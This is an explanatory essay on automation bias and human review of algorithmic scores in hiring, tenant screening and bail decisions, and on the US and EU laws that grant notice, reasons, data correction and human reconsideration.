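A broader comparison suggests that expertise and realistic tasks do reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker automation bias or none.

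Experts can also err by rejecting correct advice, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The researchers counted following wrong advice as automation bias, and found a rate of 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' training or experience seems to have made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no more likely to accept correct advice. The experiment didn't cover the other form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the software raised no alarm.

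### Admissions officers who barely reacted

A field experiment can show what experienced reviewers do when the decision is real. Deliberately giving applicants bad scores would be unethical, so in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) relied on the fact that two good models often disagree about the same person. They built two models to estimate an applicant's chance of admission to a selective US university, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but on a scale from 1 to 10 they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2021–22 cycle. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

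Among the applicants whose scores differed, officers admitted 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. A gap this small could easily be due to chance, and it didn't grow consistently when the models disagreed more. Lee and colleagues calculate that the average effect is unlikely to exceed about one percentage point, which rules out the kind of influence Wilson found. But even an effect of that size would matter to applicants, because when only about 4% get in, one percentage point would improve a person's chances by a quarter.

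The officers had several reasons not to defer to the score. The university presented it as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and no cut-off depended on it. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's school. When the two scores differed, they were only about two points apart on average, so the experiment can't show whether the officers ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences. Every applicant had a score of some kind, so the study doesn't show whether the officers would have decided differently without one.

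Professionals elsewhere have also departed from scores. Lee and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova on a child-welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of judges in Virginia, who gave young defendants lenient sentences despite high risk scores and used the scores less over time. Wilson's 25-minute experiment couldn't have detected such a gradual change. These departures may not improve decisions, since reviewers can also resist a score for bad reasons.

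### Allegheny County's housing scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decisions followed the score much more closely, though probably mainly because of the rules. The county used to rank homeless people for supportive housing with an interview of about 45 minutes that asked about drug use and mental health. In 2020 it switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which uses county records to predict whether someone will go to jail, enter hospital for a behavioural health problem or make at least four emergency-room visits in the next year. A high score helps the person because the county wants to house the most vulnerable people first.

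In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) examined what changed after the county's switch to the new tool. They looked at 6,542 assessments of single adults from 2018 to early 2022, and calculated the scores the new tool would have given people assessed under the old system. After accounting for eligibility, they found no significant relationship between these scores and who got into a housing programme before the switch. After the switch, people with higher scores were more likely to get in.

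This doesn't show that staff had automation bias. Strict eligibility rules left them little room to change anyone's place on the waiting list, so they would have had to act on the score even if they doubted it. The county also changed its housing practices during the pandemic, around the time of the switch, which could explain some of the change.

The new tool gave Black and white people similar scores, while the old interview had tended to rate white people as more vulnerable. But the racial gap in housing services persisted. Before the switch, 14.5% of assessments of Black clients and 17.6% of assessments of white clients led to a place in a programme. Afterwards, the figures were 19.5% and 23.3%.

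Much of the remaining gap arose among people whom staff assessed with a short survey instead, typically because the county had too few records about them. Staff used the survey for 24.5% of white clients and 11.8% of Black clients, and the county then used the higher of the person's two scores. Of those who took the survey, 30% of white clients and 15% of Black clients got into a programme. Only 399 assessments included the survey, and differences in eligibility could account for part of this gap. But the case shows why testing a score for bias isn't enough when some people can get a second score and others can't. (The paper discloses that one of its authors led the development of the tool and another had worked part-time for the county.)

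### Recruiters who feel in control

Reviewers can disagree with a score only if they notice that the software has influenced the decision. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. Nearly all felt that they made the hiring decisions themselves and that the AI did only minor tasks. But one said she didn't necessarily have to double-check which applicants her AI filter had removed. Another used a bot that approved 15% of applicants, and she moved them on to an interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control, because the bot did only what she told it to and she was responsible.

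The recruiters also used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise what candidates had said. One recruiter put AI summaries in the file for the hiring manager, and said it was very uncommon for anyone to go back to the transcript. A recruitment director said his team used an AI-written scoring guide without checking it. Nobody noticed that the seventh item didn't belong, so the team ranked candidates inappropriately.

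A careful reviewer who checked each candidate against that guide would have repeated the error. The experiments with résumés and applicants can't detect this kind of influence, because the researchers fixed the criteria in advance and varied only the advice. Requiring a person to approve each rejection wouldn't reveal it either.

Some of the recruiters had become suspicious of résumés that matched a posting too well. They assumed a chatbot had written them and relied instead on "gut instinct" or a "vibe check". This is resistance to AI, but it is unlikely to make hiring fairer, because a recruiter's sense of who fits in has often worked against outsiders.

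Interviews like these show how recruiters describe their work, but they don't measure how often recruiters miss an error. Surati and colleagues looked specifically for people who used generative AI, and only 19 of the 560 they contacted on LinkedIn took part. The researchers also could not compare the recruiters' accounts with what the software had done.

### Green's case against oversight rules

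If reviewers often add little, a law requiring them could do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 40 such policies. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight that the policies require. The requirement then helps to justify systems without fixing their underlying problems, and it lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

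The European rules on air passengers fit this argument. The Court of Justice upheld a system in which reviewers had rejected at least five of every six automated matches, on the condition that the human check worked properly. Nearly three years later, data protection authorities were still complaining that governments had not put the ruling into practice. The promise of human review helped save the system long before anyone could show that every country was reviewing matches as the judges required.

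Green would reverse the order. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

The proposal is sensible, but the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. The child-welfare staff caught some wrong scores, and the admissions officers weren't noticeably swayed by arbitrary ones, though Lee and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that the officers were performing the oversight that such policies assume. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's own remark that overseers are on a tight schedule and have many cases to review. That is as much a reason to give them more time as a reason not to rely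 on them.

Approval in advance also can't replace a person who looks at individual cases. A public hearing on watchlists would not have revealed that an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on Rahinah Ibrahim's form. Wilson and colleagues' results are about as discouraging for human oversight as any, yet they still want to keep people involved because people are flexible, can be held to account and have moral capacity. Green's proposal covers only governments. A landlord who buys a score has no public process to go through, so if weak reviewers were removed from private housing, realistically nobody might review the decisions.

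### Elish's moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't prevent an error may still get the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

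Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A clogged filter led to a shutdown, a relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators concluded from other readings that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, and the designers had built a control room in which the operators couldn't see what was happening.

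A leasing agent who has to approve scores without seeing the data behind them is in a similar position, although much less is at stake. The recruiter who felt in control because she was responsible is also in a similar position. If the bot is rejecting good applicants, she will have to answer for decisions she made "almost blindly".

Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions made the accident worse, and reviewers also deserve some blame if they have the record, the time and the authority to change a decision but don't bother to look. The lawsuits over screening only partly support the idea that blame falls on the nearest employee. Louis, Arroyo and Mobley all sued companies, not individual employees. CoreLogic passed responsibility down, but only to the company that had chosen the settings, not to the on-site manager who couldn't open the record.

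## Whether human overrides improve decisions

A reviewer who overrides a score may be correcting an error or adding one. To find out which, researchers have to compare what happened after the override with what would have happened without it, which they usually can't observe.

### Why overrides are hard to judge

Landlords rarely learn whether a rejected applicant would have paid, so payment records can show which bad tenants a leasing agent accepted but not which good ones she turned away. The records can also make her judgment look better than it is, because an agent who accepts only the safest tenth of applicants will have very few bad tenants, even if she rejects many good ones.

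Bail courts have the same problem, since a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way round it. They studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decided about 38,000 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judges were free to disagree. The comparison works in three steps:

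1. For each judge, count the share of defendants released, and the share of those who then missed court or were arrested again (together called misconduct).
2. Work out whom the algorithm would have released if it had released the same share of people, starting with the lowest scores. Strict judges then gain no advantage from releasing fewer people.
3. Estimate the misconduct rate for the algorithm's group, including the people in it whom judges actually jailed.

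The third step is possible because the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so they all saw similar defendants. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct by 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 16%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18% for all low-scoring defendants.

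Without the random assignment, the data would have shown only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share could have been as high as 98% if none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, since the algorithm's group would then look very safe, and as low as 0% if all of them would have.

Employers can more simply assign applicants at random to different kinds of screening and compare how the hires turn out, or look at people a manager passed over and later hired.

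### Managers who overruled a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) used the second method to check a larger comparison. They studied 15 firms that adopted an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a serious problem, as the median worker left after 99 days. People hired after a location adopted the test stayed about 25% longer.

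Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. Workers hired by managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average stayed about 6% less time than those hired by managers with an average rate, even after accounting for the location and the mix of applicants. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed.

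The data on passed-over applicants support the same conclusion. When a manager passed over a green applicant for a red one but hired the green applicant in a later month, the green applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red one. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that managers were giving up some tenure to get more productive workers.

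The main weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers. A manager whose green applicants all turned her down would appear to have overruled the test. The result held in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this error is less likely. The jobs were also simple, and the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues think managers' own impressions may be more useful in hiring for skilled jobs.

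### Six good judges out of 62

The bail judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues found that, on average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin.

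The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used.

The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Each judge's report included details outside the score, such as a description of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial officer. In a survey, the better judges said they gave much more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the officer's warnings. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested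 for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in later cases, with no detectable benefit.

Ten per cent of the 62 judges is only about six, and the estimates are too imprecise to identify them reliably. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, treats the evidence about them as suggestive. Judges in the study also usually decided from the report before speaking to the defendant, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. The study therefore shows how well judges decide from a report, but leaves open whether they would have done better by asking questions.

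Greater public scrutiny doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates barely changed.

The job test was a questionnaire, and the bail score added up points for factors such as age and past convictions. Both were very different from a modern language model, so the two studies are better read as evidence about human discretion, which did badly even against simple tools.

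A newer experiment used GPT-4 to screen applicants for teaching jobs. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports that full automation raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, or 73%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 26%. Giving human evaluators the same model as an assistant brought no improvement because, according to the paper, they systematically disregarded its advice. They thought it couldn't tell good teachers from bad ones.

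### Combining people and AI

These could be unlucky cases, so it helps to look at many experiments at once. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on many kinds of tasks. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using almost entirely new studies. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the combination did better.

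| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

An employer who gives recruiters a good tool can expect them to improve, but might do better still by using only the recruiters or only the tool, whichever is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the results of the 2024 analysis this way. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

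The second row of the table uses a demanding standard, because an employer doesn't know in advance whether its recruiters or its software will do better. The 2026 figure in that row comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This result is exploratory, but two field experiments in hiring are consistent with it.

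### AI interviews and human decisions

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to interview with a human recruiter, interview with an AI voice agent, or choose between the two. A human recruiter always made the decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

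The AI's interviews led to offers for 9.73% of applicants, compared with 8.70% for interviews by people. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. The extra hires don't seem to have been weaker. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. The 2026 version of the paper also reports that productivity did not fall.

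The AI's interviews covered more topics on average, and what applicants said in them was more like what earns an offer in a human interview. Recruiters also gave more weight to the language test when they hadn't done the interview themselves. Applicants reported less gender discrimination, at 3.3% compared with 6.0% after human interviews. On the other hand, 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study.)

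This study shows that people can decide well when software gathers the information for them, at least in one company and one kind of job. It didn't test overrides, because the AI made no recommendations that people could override.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing overrides. Its 1,108 candidates for technical jobs had all completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only a résumé and a score for how well it matched the job, while others also saw a report on the interview. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had picked them. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

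The recruiters who had the report in effect overrode the résumé score by picking people with lower scores, and this improved their decisions. One reason may be that candidates exaggerate on their résumés. In a second experiment, about a fifth of the candidates who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI judged they lacked.

The true gap could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimated 17.5 points. Passing an interview also isn't the same as doing the job well, and two of the researchers work for the company that sells the interviews. When the company made the interview part of a normal application, three-quarters of the people invited never finished it, so much of the burden of providing better information fell on applicants.

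AI can also put people off applying. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment in which application rates were 4.6 percentage points lower for women and 3.2 points lower for men when AI alone judged the applications. Rates were also lower when a person and an AI judged them together. Yet 78% of the Philippine applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, so the reaction probably depends on the job and on what the AI does.

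### The recruiter AI would replace

Software that treats some groups worse than others may still be fairer than the people it replaces. The résumé audits took their method from correspondence studies, which are experiments on human employers. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* notes that in these studies, applicants with white-sounding names get more callbacks than those with African-American names. It also cites data from real recruitment platforms, where recruiters sent 4% to 19% fewer messages to people from immigrant and minority backgrounds than to other citizens. The audits of language models should be compared with this evidence of human bias.

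The same paper compares human recruiting, automated recruiting and a combination of the two at Jobindex, the Danish company whose recruiters can start from a recommended list. A ratio of 1 would mean that women and men in the database were equally likely to be contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance of contact relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
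| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters produced more balanced lists of candidates than the software did, and the lists were most balanced when recruiters also used the software, although Jobindex hides candidates' names and photos from them. But recruiters decided when to use the software's list, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. Jobindex also doesn't know who was hired, so the data can't show whether the more balanced lists contained better candidates.

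### When an override helps

These results suggest that overrides improve accuracy when the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks and uses it consistently. The recruiters with interview reports and the six or so good judges had such information. The other judges had the same reports as the good ones but used them badly. Hoffman's managers could interview applicants, but whatever they learned didn't make up for their mistakes.

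As an example with invented numbers, suppose a score rejects 200 apartment applicants and the landlord lets a reviewer accept 40 of them. Past landlords have written good references for 60% of the applicants who would pay rent and 10% of those who wouldn't. If the score is weak, half of the 200 would have paid, compared with only a fifth if it is strong.

| How the reviewer picks the 40 | Weak score | Strong score |
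|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling unrelated to payment | 20 pay, 20 don't | 8 pay, 32 don't |
| References for half the files, gut feeling for the rest | 27 pay, 13 don't | 16 pay, 24 don't |
| References every time | 34 pay, 6 don't | 24 pay, 16 don't |

If refusing a good tenant is as bad as accepting a bad one, overrides help whenever more than half of the 40 pay their rent. A reviewer who often forgets to check references still improves decisions somewhat when the score is weak, but makes them worse when the score is strong. With the strong score, only a reviewer who checks references every time helps. So as software improves, reviewers need better information, and need to check it more consistently, to improve on its decisions.

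The landlord could also feed the references into the score, which would remove this reviewer's advantage. The reviewer would then have only unrecorded information to add, such as what a former landlord says on the phone. Reviewers may neglect even this information if the software is persuasive. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing people an AI's reasoning made them rely less on what only they knew. But in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that explained itself, so it isn't clear that hiding the reasoning would be better.

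The discussion so far treats accuracy as the goal, but a reviewer may knowingly give up some accuracy to show mercy. Suppose the landlord with the weak score reserves 10 of the 40 places for applicants in hardship, with or without references. If hardship is unrelated to payment in this group, about five of those ten won't pay, compared with one or two if the reviewer had gone by references. The landlord may be willing to accept three or four more unpaid tenancies to house people who have nowhere else to go.

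In the data, a manager who knowingly hired an applicant rated red because the applicant had been out of work for a year would appear to have made a mistake. This matters less for the bail judges, because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. An employer or landlord who wants to allow for mercy would need reviewers to record their reason for each exception, to distinguish merciful exceptions from careless ones.

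## What the law requires: notice, reasons and a human reviewer

Laws on automated screening mostly give applicants some mix of four rights: to know that software was involved, to get reasons, to correct the data, and to have a human reconsider the decision. How many of these rights a rejected applicant has depends on where she applied, what she applied for, and how much the software contributed to the decision. Few laws require an employer or landlord to record why a reviewer departed from a score.

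### Knowing that software played a part

In the United States, the oldest of these rights comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which applies whether or not a decision is automated. A landlord who turns someone away even partly because of a screening report must tell them so, name the company that supplied it, and explain that they can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute its contents. An employer needs the applicant's written permission before ordering a report, and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. A job applicant can therefore point out an error, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, while the job is still open, but a tenant may learn of the error only after the apartment is gone.

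The Act covers only reports that an outside company assembles, so it usually doesn't cover software that an employer runs on its own applicants' résumés. (The plaintiffs suing Eightfold are trying to bring hiring scores under the Act.) Newer state laws cover more. From January 1, 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires businesses to tell people beforehand that they use such software, though a prominent notice or link near the application form is enough. After an adverse decision, businesses have 30 days to describe in plain language what they decided and what part the software played.

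California's new privacy regulations start on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the notice there must also describe what the human does and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. But the regulations apply only to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado sets no minimum size, so the owner of four apartments there has duties that the same owner in California would almost certainly not have.

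In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that they leave entirely to software. Article 26 of the newer AI Act extends this requirement to decisions that software only assists, if the Act classes the system as high-risk. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and assessing the risk that travellers pose, but not tenant screening as such. The AI Act duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported.

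### Getting reasons

Mary Louis knew that a score had counted against her but not how SafeRent had arrived at it. American credit-reporting law wouldn't have helped her find out. Under that law, the refusal notice must state that the screening company didn't make the decision and can't explain it, and the landlord has no duty to explain it either.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision based solely on automated processing. After a lender refused credit to a woman known in court as OQ, she asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA answered, as other credit agencies could, that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. It also said that the details were a trade secret.

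On December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice rejected this defence. It held that calculating the score is an automated decision if lenders draw on it strongly. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in nearly all cases when the applicant's score was low. Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the judges wanted to close a gap in which the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency that could explain it had no duty to do so.

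Louis faced such a gap. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a European court could have treated her score of 324 as the decision and required SafeRent to explain it. The American appeals court that cleared CoreLogic took nearly the opposite view of who was responsible, although CoreLogic's customers had at least written the rule themselves.

Boardman and Lölfing, who advise companies on data protection, think people have overstated the ruling's reach. It doesn't apply where a lender gives significant weight to other factors, and they note that credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to decide on the score alone. But a contract is weak evidence of what lenders do. For example, CrimSAFE's instruction to verify records didn't help Mikhail Arroyo. A better objection is that an agency's duties now depend on how its customers use the score, which the agency may not know and which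 may differ from one lender to the next.

In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must get an explanation that lets her understand which of her data were used in the assessment and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, since hardly anyone could follow it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be more useful.

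Louis was 119 points short. An explanation of this kind might have told her how many of those points she lost through missed card payments. It wouldn't have covered her voucher if the formula ignored it, but a list of the data SafeRent used would have let her see that the voucher was missing. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't make a blanket exception for trade secrets.

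These cases still require a decision that counts as solely automated, but Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't. Someone rejected with the help of a high-risk system can ask the employer or lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect them, and they must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the article relies on the same high-risk category as the postponed duties, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

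Colorado law entitles a rejected applicant to learn, on request, the name of the system and its developer, and the types and sources of data the system used. The statute requires the main factors behind a score to be available to the human reviewer, but doesn't expressly give the applicant a right to see them. California's regulations go further, since a consumer can ask for the output itself and the parameters that produced it.

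### Correcting the data

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is strongest on correcting errors. Screening companies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" in their reports. If someone disputes an entry, the company must investigate for free, usually within 30 days, and delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. People can also sue over inaccuracies, as Sergio Ramirez did. The Act excludes some accurate entries because of their age, such as eviction suits more than seven years old.

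None of this keeps the apartment available while the company investigates. If the dispute fails, the applicant may add only a short statement to her file. The company can limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. A landlord who sees only a score would never read the statement, and it presumably doesn't affect the score.

Colorado's law lets people correct factual errors in data used in an adverse decision, whether or not a screening company supplied the data. This right doesn't cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The widow in the earlier example could have the date of her conviction corrected, but not a low score calculated from payments she did miss. The GDPR also lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but a record of a missed payment is accurate even if the bank had frozen the account. Anyone whose complaint is about fairness or mercy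 needs a person to reconsider the decision.

A correction may also have to reach several companies. Colorado's October draft rules addressed this by giving a business 15 days to list every third party that held the relevant data. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected that no company could trace its suppliers' suppliers so quickly, and asked that businesses name only the party that gave them the data directly. That would cost businesses much less, but someone whose name a distant data broker had attached to the wrong record would have to trace the error back one company at a time.

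### Having a person look again

As written, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the most protection. It forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even under an exception, the person can generally ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

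The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, this would exempt any decision that an employee approved with a single click. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that reading in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers in Britain and Portugal whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had examined each case, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges found that Uber hadn't shown the team's part to be much more than symbolic, partly because it hadn't established what qualifications the reviewers had. In a companion case, the court also applied the rules on automated decisions to Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose software gave drivers a fraud probability score.

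Britain has since put a version of this test into legislation and loosened the ban. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may now generally make such decisions, as long as they inform the person affected, let them respond and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

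The European Commission has proposed a similar change, which would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*. A company could also call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi fears that automation would become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention a formality. As of March 2026 this was still a proposal, separate from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July. If it passes, more people will have to ask for a human reviewer where they might previously have had one from the start, and many won't ask.

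The AI Act requires human oversight but gives applicants no right to have a person review their case. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires employers and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties, too, now start in December 2027. Awareness alone may not help much, since participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment let the tool's bias affect their choices even when they thought poorly of its advice.

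Colorado offers an actual appeal and sets unusually demanding requirements for the reviewer. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence available, and know the main factors behind the output, and must not "default to the system output". WinnResidential's on-site manager couldn't open Mikhail Arroyo's record, and so would not have met these requirements.

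But a business has to provide this only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Rules that the state adopted on November 19, 2026, list the factors to consider, including the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of review and whether qualified staff are available. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company that refuses a review has to support its refusal with specific evidence.

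The time reviews take depends mostly on how many people ask for one. In an invented example, an employer rejects 245 of 250 applicants, one in ten of those rejected requests a review, and each review takes 20 minutes. The reviews then take about eight hours per vacancy, which is modest for an accountant's job but a lot for a warehouse job that the employer has to fill again every few months. An employer could most easily argue that review is unreasonable for jobs like the warehouse one, where rejected applicants are also least able to argue back.

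Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that an employer that accepts a request has 10 days to confirm it and 45 to finish the review, in which AI "may not assist". The ban should stop a company from using one model to approve another's decision. It also rules out a legitimate use, such as having a language model check the widow's bank statement against her letter, and will make each review slower.

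California's privacy regulations let a business choose between allowing people to opt out of an automated decision and offering them an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn it. A business that offers the appeal can therefore put everyone through the software first. Employers are exempt from offering applicants either option if they use the system only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Applicants who suspect that a tool is biased will rarely be able to show that the exemption doesn't apply.

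California's Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, protects people who already have a job. From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the software, a person must corroborate the decision and the employer must tell the worker so in writing. The employer can't use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring.

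The reviewer may corroborate the output using the same data that produced it, which is the law's weak point. If a tracking device wrongly recorded a driver as idle, a reviewer who checks the device's log will see the same false record. The law also allows personnel files, witness interviews and other evidence, but an employer in a hurry can skip them. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, according to the National Law Review.

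### One applicant under four rules

Suppose software ranks a woman 180th out of 250 applicants, and the employer rejects her. It may be that nobody opened her application. A recruiter may have opened it, seen the rank and clicked "reject" within ten seconds. Or a recruiter may have read it closely, looked at her work samples and interviewed her, with the rank visible throughout. The laws treat these cases differently, depending on their wording.

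| Wording | Nobody opened it | Ten-second look | Full review, rank visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely" (GDPR) | Applies | Probably applies | Doesn't apply |
| "Without human involvement" (California privacy rules) | Applies | Probably applies | Doesn't apply |
| "Primarily relies" (SB 947, if it covered hiring) | Breaks the ban on sole reliance | Probably applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado) | Applies | Applies | Applies unless the employer proves independent review |

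The middle column is the least certain. California's privacy rules give the clearest test, under which a human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision. SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", but once a worker shows that the employer used software, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules.

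Colorado differs most in the last column. An output materially influences a decision there if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that Colorado, unlike some other states, has no blanket exception for decisions that a human reviews. Under the adopted rules, Staney explains, the state presumes that a score materially influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the recruiter reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.
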